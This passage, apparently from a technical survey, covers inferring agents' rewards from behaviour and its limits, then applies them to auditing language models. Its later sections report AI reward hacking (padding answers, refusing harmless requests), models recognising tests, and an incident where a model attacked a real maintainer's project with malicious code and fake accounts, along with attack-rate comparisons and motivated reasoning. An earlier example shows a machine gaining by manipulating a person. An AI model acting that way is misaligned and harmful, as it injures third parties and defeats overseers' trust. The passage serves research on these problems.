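The firm with uncontrollable productivity passed the test. The observed environments had productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. The reward was far from unique, but all compatible rewards gave the right investment policy for shocks of size 0.6. Rolland and colleagues also placed an agent on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind pushed it one cell further. Observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, and more agents added nothing. They conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on how many directions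 the wind can take.

Behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour under any third in the same environment if one action gives the same result whether it comes before or after any other action. Moves on an unbounded grid meet this condition, since going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. On a grid with edges, the order of moves sometimes matters, but the prediction still worked in the test by Rolland and colleagues, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

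These conditions either hold or don't, and they assume the observer knows the policies exactly. An observer who has only estimates of the policies also wants to know how bad a nearly correct reward can be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied this in 2024. According to Belomestny and colleagues, they analysed the performance lost when someone uses an arbitrary compatible reward in a new environment.

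### Other players as part of the environment

In a game, the other players are part of each agent's environment. Suppose that an agent treats its partner's policy as fixed, and that its reward depends only on the state and its own action. Changing the partner's policy then changes the agent's transition probabilities. If the observer knows how each partner behaves, watching the agent with two different partners is the same as watching it in two environments, and the rank condition applies unchanged.

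The observer needs to see the agent with more partners if its reward also depends on the partner's action. With two states and two actions for each player, the reward consists of eight numbers, or seven after allowing for the constant. The agent's behaviour with any one partner supplies only two independent frequencies, one for each state, so the observer needs to see it with at least four partners. If the reward didn't depend on the partner's action, there would be three unknowns, and two partners could be enough. These counts are only minimums, and partners who behave too similarly would add little information.

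### Environments and energies

An observer can learn more about an agent's reward by changing its environment, just as a physicist can learn more about a potential by changing the energy. Measurements at a single energy give limited information about the potential, but the same potential must also produce the results at every other energy. The example of the agent at the exit worked the same way, with the time cost corresponding to the energy. In the reward problem, the nearest counterpart is the discount factor, because it is also a single number that changes the behaviour without changing the unknown function.

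The similarity extends to stability. Any range of time costs, however narrow, determines the exit model's state cost in principle, and two discount factors can determine a reward however close they are. In both cases, the errors grow as the range or gap shrinks.

The two problems need very different amounts of data. A reward over n states and k actions is a list of nk numbers, and each environment supplies n(k − 1) numbers without adding unknowns. Two environments can therefore be enough. A potential is an unknown function on a line, and the exit model gives only one number per time cost, so no finite set of measurements determines it. The observer of an agent loses this advantage when the state is continuous, because the policy is then a function too and the slow rates of Belomestny and colleagues apply.

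The physicist also has better reason to believe that the unknown stays the same. In the standard scattering problem the potential does not depend on the energy of the wave, whereas a person may want different things in a new place. An observer can detect some of these changes with the two-environment equations, but not all. Suppose the two-state agent's rewards are all equal until the door jams, and it then finds trying the jammed door unpleasant, which lowers its reward for doing so by 1. It will choose "move" less often in B. An observer who assumes that the reward has not changed will wrongly conclude that moving from A to B earns 1 more than staying in A, and all the equations will hold exactly.

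## When the agent's decision rule or surroundings are unknown

The uniqueness results so far assumed that the observer knew the agent's decision rule, as a physicist knows the Schrödinger equation, but nobody knows the decision rule for people. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that fully explaining how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, and treating these failings as random noise misses their patterns.

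### Pairs of rules and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer from behaviour when both the reward and the decision rule are unknown. Their other assumptions make inference easier: the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's action in every state. The decision rule, which they call a planner, can be any function p from rewards to policies, so it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

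Compatibility does not restrict the reward at all. For any R, there is a rule that turns it into π, namely the rule that turns every reward into π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, but the consequences are serious. Here are four pairs that fit the driver who turns left towards her office:

| Decision rule | Reward | Description of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | She wants to reach the office and chooses well |
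| Anti-rational | −R | She wants to avoid the office and always makes the worst choice |
| Fixed habit | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and turns left regardless |
| Greedy | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | She likes turning left |

Observing the driver in more environments doesn't distinguish the first two pairs, because the worst way to pursue −R is the best way to pursue R on any road network. A habit can also account for the driver's behaviour in many environments if it includes enough rules, such as "turn right during roadworks".

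An entropy-regularised agent also behaves identically to an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward. Its choice probabilities depend on Q/λ, which stays the same if the reward and the temperature λ both change sign. Even an observer who is certain of the softmax formula therefore has to assume that λ is positive to rule out the anti-rational agent.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and co-workers (2017) to show this. For every policy a helper might follow, there is a reward under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward. Since every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, the helper cannot rule that reward out.

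A machine that maximises an inferred reward may gain by manipulating the person. Suppose her true reward gives her a total of 10 if the machine leaves her alone. The machine is 99% sure of this reward and gives 1% to a rival hypothesis, under which she would remain rational after manipulation, so that whatever it made her pursue would be what she wanted in that situation. It could make her pursue something easy, which would be worth 100 under the rival hypothesis and 9.5 under her true reward. The expected total is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so manipulation looks better than leaving her alone. Observing her behaviour cannot rule out the rival hypothesis, because both hypotheses predict the same actions before and after the manipulation.

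### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't exclude the strange ones.

Whichever pair compatible with the behaviour is simplest, applying its rule to its reward gives the policy π. A few more lines of code turn π into the fixed-habit rule and attach a reward of zero, so the habit pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most some small constant c. The same argument works for the greedy pair. Getting from (p, R) to the anti-rational pair (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so their complexities also differ by at most c.

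The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and all the others have very long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement. More data doesn't help identify the true pair, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour and only the preference for simplicity can rank them.

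Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the habit pair, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a reasonable pair includes information that is not in the policy. This evidence is plausible, but the main argument holds even if the conjecture is false, because the reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the habit pair and its own negative, and simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

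Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the rule and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the habit and greedy pairs in the table, but it would allow an agent that follows a habit in some states and greedily pursues an invented reward in the others.

### Assumptions and evidence that can separate the pairs

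Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't be learned from observation alone. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

Even a weak assumption can be useful. If the observer assumes only that the driver gets what she wants more often than she would by chance, the observer can rule out both the anti-rational driver and the one who wants nothing. This assumption doesn't rule out the driver who likes turning left, because she always gets what she wants. To rule her out, the observer has to assume something about the reward, for example that it depends on places and not on actions.

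Knowing about particular biases also helps. Suppose a smoker keeps buying cigarettes and paying for courses to help him quit. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has to treat one of these habits as a repeated accident, but one who allows for a bias towards immediate pleasure can infer that he wants to quit. Evans and co-workers (2015) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Shah and co-workers (2019) learned the decision rule itself from data. One version of their method starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the rule to fit the behaviour. Skalse expects such methods to produce more accurate models, but thinks no realistic model of people will be entirely free of error.

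The observer can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins the money. Alice calls, which is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

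If Alice is a computer program, reading its code can settle the question. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Watching Alice in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's hand, would help most people decide what she wants, but only because they already make normative assumptions about her.

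### Motion that the agent did not cause

An observer who knows the decision rule may still not know the agent's surroundings. In the Schrödinger model, the inversion formula requires the free motion b, but the observer often sees only the total drift w = b + u, where u is the steering. Someone watching a swimmer from a distance, for example, cannot tell how much of her movement comes from the current.

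With free motion b(x), the long-run Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is

c = f + ½J'' + bJ' − ½(J')².

Since u = −J', this gives f = ½u² + ½u' + bu + c. Replacing u by w − b gives

f = ½(w² + w') − ½(b² + b') + c.

The observer can compute the first bracket from the record, but not the second. Suppose the total drift is w = −x, so the swimmer always tends to return to the origin. Three different currents give three different costs, up to a constant:

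| Free motion b | Steering u | State cost f | What the swimmer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x | ½x² | To be near the origin |
| −x | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| −2x | x | −1.5x² | To be far from the origin |

The potential in the Schrödinger equation is the same in all three cases. For unit noise, Claeys and colleagues give this potential as b² + b' + 2f, which here equals x² plus a constant. The swimmer's movements therefore determine the potential, but not how much of it comes from the current and how much from her cost. Claeys and colleagues' exact solution for linear drift and quadratic cost covers all three swimmers, even the third, whose cost has no lower bound.

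If the current stops, the three swimmers behave differently. The first still returns to the origin, the second drifts at random, and the third swims away from the origin. If more than about 0.9 time units remain before the deadline, the third swimmer has no best strategy, because she can gain without limit by going further out.

The observer can find the current by watching a piece of driftwood, or by changing the current by a known amount. Suppose the observer knows that the current is linear and adds a drift of −x. The total drift becomes −1.41x for the first swimmer, −2x for the second and −2.45x for the third, so the observer can identify both the current and the cost. This assumes that each swimmer knows about the change, responds optimally, and doesn't behave differently because she is being tested. An experiment can therefore reveal unknown surroundings when the decision rule is known,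 but no experiment of this kind can distinguish a rational agent from its anti-rational twin.

### How wrong an almost correct rule can be

In practice, an observer usually has a decision rule that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in the rule are harmless. The agent turns its true reward R* into a policy by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f and infers a reward R_h that satisfies

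f(R_h) = g(R*).

They call f robust to g if R_h is always equivalent to R*. They also require that f can account for every policy g produces, and that f leads to a reward equivalent to R* when f is the correct rule.

Skalse and Abate call two rewards equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive factor, and changes to the rewards for different next states that leave the average reward for each action the same.

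The results cover three assumed decision rules. One is the Boltzmann rule, which applies the softmax formula to Q-values calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. The entropy-regularised agent instead accounts for the randomness of its own future choices.

| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximisation | None | None |
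| Boltzmann rule | Any true rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Wrong temperature only |
| Entropy-regularised | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

For example, suppose a diner chooses the best of three dishes 50% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 30%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule correctly infers which dish is best but gets the order of the other two wrong.

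Assuming the wrong temperature multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the observer will mispredict the agent's choices when a known payment is added. If an agent with temperature λ = 1 is indifferent between two actions, adding a bonus of 1 to one of them will make the agent choose that action 73% of the time. An observer who assumes λ = 2 will predict 62%.

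Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three rules is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. That result required exact equivalence between rewards, and they assumed that small errors would lead to similar rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this assumption and found that small errors do not guarantee similar rewards.

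To calculate the distance between two rewards, each is first replaced by the version with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it only by shaping or by changes that preserve the averages. Both results are then scaled to length 1, and the distance is half the length of their difference. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An assumed rule is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one and the conditions from the earlier paper still hold.

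For the Boltzmann and entropy-regularised rules, Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the assumed rule is harmless to within ε exactly when the agent behaves as that rule would for some reward within ε of the agent's own. An error in the discount factor, however small, fails this test for every ε below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their definition the angle between them is 60 degrees, and a right angle corresponds to a distance of 0.71.

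An investment example shows how a small error in the discount factor can reverse a preference. At each step, an agent is in state A or B and freely chooses its next state. Being in B means owning an asset worth 1,000. The agent pays 890 to buy the asset, receives 110 for each step it keeps it, and gets 1,000 when it sells. With a discount factor of 0.89, these payments are pure shaping and do not affect the agent's choices. The agent also gets a reward of 1 each time it enters or stays in B, so with λ = 1 it chooses B 73% of the time.

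Now suppose an observer knows the payments but thinks the discount factor is 0.9. The observer then calculates that the asset earns 10 per step more than it should. A softmax agent with that incentive would almost always choose B, but this one does so only 73% of the time. The observer therefore infers that the agent dislikes B by 9 per step, when in fact the agent likes B by 1. Under the true discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is 1, the maximum. Errors this large are hard to avoid with people, because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

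An error in the transition probabilities can do similar damage, as in the earlier example of an action that earns or loses 1,000.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule turns rewards into policies continuously, no bound on the policy error guarantees a distance below 1. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 prefers tea to coffee by 0.01. It chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and if it preferred coffee by the same amount, it would choose tea 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. This mistake matters little because the agent hardly cares which drink it gets, but the distance ignores the strength of preferences and so counts it as a complete failure.

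All these results concern the worst case over a very broad set of rewards. If the asset in the investment example were worth 10 instead of 1,000, the observer would infer a liking of 0.9, close to the true value of 1. A reliable limit on the size of such payments would therefore prevent the reversal. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards as one way to avoid their negative results, but note that the observer must then make sure the true reward is among those that remain.

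### Beliefs and preferences

The observer also needs to know what the agent believes about its surroundings. Suppose a swimmer in still water steers at −x. If she knows the water is still, her cost is ½x². If she wrongly believes that a current of −½x is carrying her back, the same steering implies a cost of x², because she steers just as hard even though she expects the current to help.

Economists treat this as part of the identification problem. Rawat and Rust describe a policy as the result of a discount factor, a reward and beliefs about transition probabilities, and ask whether an observer can recover all three from the policy. The observer cannot do this without further restrictions. With 10 states and five actions, unknown beliefs add 450 unknowns to the 50 rewards, while the policy provides only 40 independent numbers.

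For example, suppose a commuter carries an umbrella 73% of the time, and carrying it lowers her utility by 1. With λ = 1, the expected loss of utility from leaving it at home must be 2. She may think there is a 20% chance of rain and lose 10 if she gets wet, or think there is a 50% chance and lose 4. If a forecast convinces her that the chance is 20%, she will carry the umbrella as often as before in the first case but only 45% of the time in the second.

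The usual assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is that the agent's beliefs are correct. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happened. Some newer methods skip this estimate and learn directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, although they leave the probabilities implicit.

When the reward is known, the observer can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson and co-workers (2025) did this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they recovered how servers think serve direction affects their chances. They argue that the players serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted. The method works for tennis because the rules make the reward fairly clear, which is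 rarely true elsewhere.

Even then, a mistake can come from false beliefs or from failing to work out the best action from correct beliefs. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on how to tell these causes apart, or on how to infer the rewards of people who settle for a choice that is good enough.

Models built on these assumptions can still predict well. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. A success like this supports using the reward, beliefs and decision rule together for prediction, but it does not confirm each part separately, because the anti-rational version of the model would have made the same prediction.

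## Inferring an AI system's values from its outputs

A language model is an agent whose actions are words. Its developers choose the objective they train it on, whereas nobody knows the decision rule that people follow. An observer who knows the form of that objective can use an exact formula to calculate the reward from the probabilities of the model's answers. This is the reward the developers used in training, which may not be what the finished system pursues.

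### A formula for the training reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it so that its answers earn a high reward. The reward r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x often comes from a second network, which developers fit to people's judgements about which answers are better. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the training then maximises

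E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measured the cost of control in Todorov's problem. This is in fact his problem with a single step, with the reference model as the free motion and −r/β as the state cost. The solution has the same form:

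π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, call this policy π*. The objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and co-workers made this version well known in 2023, when they built a training method on it called Direct Preference Optimization.

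Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares two of them. Suppose β = 0.1, and the reference model gives a short answer to some question 60% of the time and a long one 40% of the time. After training, the figures are 20% and 80%. The long answer's reward is then higher by

0.1 × [log(0.8/0.4) − log(0.2/0.6)] = 0.18.

The formula doesn't let us compare the rewards of answers to different prompts. If the developers had added 10 to the reward of every answer to a medical question, the trained model would be the same, just as a bonus for sunny days doesn't change a driver's route. The unknown term β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can reach on the prompt x, so it corresponds to the free value v(s) of a state in a Markov decision process. This term matters more when the model works as an agent, because what the model writes then affects which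 prompts it receives next. The formula also scores only whole answers, and the possible ways of dividing a score among the words differ from one another by reward shaping.

### What the observer needs to know

The observer needs the reference model because how often the trained model gives each answer can be misleading on its own. Suppose the reference model in the example had given the long answer 90% of the time instead of 40%, and the trained model still gave it 80% of the time. The long answer's reward would then be 0.08 lower than the short one's. Training would have discouraged long answers, and the trained model would still favour them only because the reference model did. An outsider who can query the trained model but not the reference model can't tell these two cases apart.

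A wrong value of β does less damage, because, like a wrong temperature, it leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training only approaches. If training stopped when every log ratio was halfway to its optimal value, the observer would infer reward differences half their true size. Rare answers are a more serious problem, and a dangerous answer may well be rare. If the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million times and training draws 100,000 answers to that prompt, there is about a 90% chance that the answer never comes up. Its final probability then depends on how the network generalised from other answers, not on its own reward.

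The observer can't tell from the fit whether the model is optimal, because any model with the same set of possible answers as the reference model is optimal for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref). This reward has the same form as the earlier λ log π, with π divided by π_ref.

### Experiments that recover rewards

Several groups have tried to recover rewards from trained language models. Joselowitz and co-workers used inverse reinforcement learning in 2025. Patel, Bou and colleagues objected in *Learning from Failures* (2025) that such methods treat all comparisons as equally informative.

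For their experiments, Patel and colleagues trained several language models to write less toxic text, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. They took prompts from a public collection and kept only those with a toxicity score above 0.3. The training reward came from a public toxicity classifier, so they knew which reward their method should recover. They then paired outputs of each detoxified model with outputs of the original and looked for a weighted sum of the original model's features that scored the detoxified outputs higher. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

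They report that this recovers the classifier's reward better than standard methods do, as measured by how well it classifies outputs and by STARC, the family of distances that includes Skalse and Abate's measure. When they retrained a model on the recovered reward, its toxicity fell almost as much as when they used the classifier itself. This is good evidence that the recovered reward is useful for the same task.

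Their theorem is less convincing. It states that each failure shrinks the set of rewards that fit, because the preferred output's reward must now be higher by a margin M. But any weights that already rank the pair correctly can meet the margin if we multiply them by a large enough number. The margin therefore excludes small weights and exact ties, but no other ranking of the outputs. Some failures may also be mislabelled pairs in which the original model wrote the milder text, and the method counts these more heavily too. The toxicity classifier can identify such pairs, but an auditor who already has the classifier has little need to infer the reward.

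Patel and colleagues also assume that the reward depends on the output and not on the prompt. This links the prompts and removes the free term for each prompt. The assumption is reasonable for toxicity but would fail for truthfulness, since "yes" can be the right answer to one question and wrong for another.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, consider an auditor who can draw answers from the trained model and the reference model but has no access to the reward or the training logs. They train a scoring network to pick out the trained model's answer to a prompt from a set in which all the other answers come from the reference model. The ideal score is log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the network learns the reward in units of β without calculating Z(x).

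Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. One was in an artificial set-up with a deliberately imperfect reward, and the other two were padding answers and refusing harmless requests. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards was at least 0.89 in every configuration. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. In direct comparisons with the original models, the new ones won 48% to 52% of the time.

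Beigi and colleagues then split each score into contributions from separate features to find out what the reward favoured. They looked for features whose contributions were unusually large in known examples of hacking. For instance, if a feature normally adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on the hacked examples, it is three standard deviations above normal. Their threshold for flagging a feature was two. Using the flagged features, they identified hacked answers with a precision above 90%. Given one hacked and one honest answer, the method ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 58 to 79% for a simple threshold on the reward. Removing or penalising these features in further training reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

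A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the reward unexplained, and that fifth could include the answers an auditor cares about most. If the correlation covers answers to different prompts, it also depends on the free term for each prompt, which the training task does not determine. The diagnosis needs examples of hacking, so the auditor has to know what kind to look for. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model, but say their method needs only a reward that explains how training changed the behaviour, not the exact one.

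### What the system pursues

In both studies, the ground truth was the reward the researchers used in training. The experiments show that an auditor can partly recover this reward from the trained model. An outsider might learn a lot from that, for example that a company had rewarded its model for flattering customers. But the developers already know the training reward, and they want to find out what kind of system it produced.

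Suppose detoxification produces one model that avoids a list of offensive words and another that avoids humiliating people. Both write equally mild text on the training prompts, and the formula gives the same reward for both. But if someone asks for a polite sentence that will humiliate a colleague, only the first model will write it. The formula would give the same reward even for a stored table of the training answers, which has no objective.

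The usual remedy is to observe the system in more environments. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can design the environments can recover a state-only reward up to scale and shift. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that the assumptions behind this approach hold for language models, which do not perfectly maximise a reward or perfectly carry their goals over to new environments. They also point out that a system with unintended goals might behave well because doing so serves those goals.

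### Systems that can recognise a test

The theorems on several environments assume that the agent has the same reward and decision rule in all of them, whether or not anyone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies systems whose behaviour can depend on the test itself. An evaluation is a finite set of possible exchanges between a tester and a system. The system's policy π(a | h, z) can depend on the exchange so far, h, and on a signal z. The signal can be anything the system can detect that correlates with being tested, such as the typical wording of test questions. A system is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on such a signal, even if it has no concept of a test. A hypothesis about its values is verifiable if no other hypothesis leads to the same distribution of test results.

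The theorem has three premises:

- The tester sees behaviour only in a finite set of exchanges.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which the policy depends on z.
- Two of the hypotheses lead to the same behaviour in every tested exchange and to different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that the test cannot distinguish those two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of each exchange is a product of the tester's and the system's probabilities, averaged over the signal. If the system's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so are the products and any score the tester calculates from the exchanges.

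The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. Two such hypotheses can exist without any signal, as with the agent in room C, whose behaviour did not reveal whether it preferred A or B. An observer of that agent can lock room C and see where it goes. Evaluation awareness makes the problem harder to fix, because if a system recognises tests, a new test may only provide another example of how it behaves when tested.

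Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that any system conceals its values. Tests can still find failures and show how a system behaves in the situations they cover. The theorem applies equally to a system that adapts to tests for a purpose and to one that has learned to rely on features that tests happen to share. In a grid-world example, every test layout has guardrails next to the lava, but only half the layouts in later use do. An agent that always avoids lava passes the tests, but so do one that gets lost without guardrails and one that takes dangerous shortcuts without them. Santos-Grueiro also built a demonstration model whose compliance was perfect when the signs of a test were explicit but less clear-cut when they were only implied.

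A further result suggests that testers can limit the problem by making tests harder to tell apart from real use. If the two are equally likely, the frequency of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test. For example, if the system's only clue lets it guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02, and no behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If tests and real use look exactly alike to the system, the difference must be zero.

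The bound limits how much the frequency of misbehaviour can differ between tests and real use, but not how much harm the misbehaviour does. Suppose a system misbehaves only on a cue that occurs in one in a thousand real conversations and never in tests. The frequencies differ by 0.1 percentage points, and the tester would see nothing wrong, but over a million conversations a day the system would misbehave a thousand times.

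### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to investigate this kind of uncertainty after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 exercises in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

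The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Its behaviour could therefore mean either that it was unwilling to harm real people but wrong about who was real, or that it gave little weight to whether its targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the information given to the model. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope or cause harm.

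After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question, because when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions clearly diverged in just three models.

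These results are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The investigators suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

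Asking a model about its values is also not enough to infer them, because its answers can differ from its actions. A direct question and a long task are different prompts, and even under ideal conditions the reward formula compares only responses to the same prompt. Training could therefore reward honest answers about harm and still favour harmful actions during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suggest that alignment training may have generalised differently to the two situations.

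They then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models, including several from OpenAI, made such attacks. Each model had a security exercise to solve and an opportunity to attack an unrelated project.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
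| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score but behaved differently. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack without trying to deliver it, while Opus 5.5 never went that far. GPT-5.5 also cited mainly practical difficulties as its reasons for not attacking, so it might attack if attacking were easier. It often did attack in the replays of the July incident.

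A model's beliefs about its situation make the scores harder to interpret. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects no harm, so the test could overestimate how often it would attack in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back, so the test could underestimate the danger. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' lower attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising tests.

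They advise treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since some models also mention simulations in real use. This is sensible, because a system that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake is dangerous if it forms that belief too easily. The advice does not help with interpreting good behaviour from a model that has recognised it is being tested.

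### How much a developer can conclude

Anthropic has to make this kind of judgement about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately bad training processes, on how the current models were trained, and on its alignment assessment. The report lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

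METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change.

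Skalse and colleagues proposed that a conclusion is safe to draw if it holds for every reward that fits the data. An argument from capability passes this test. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever its values are, so nobody has to identify them. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an AI system, which they cannot do with a human subject. A language model represents its current state as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can search these for information that its outputs do not reveal.

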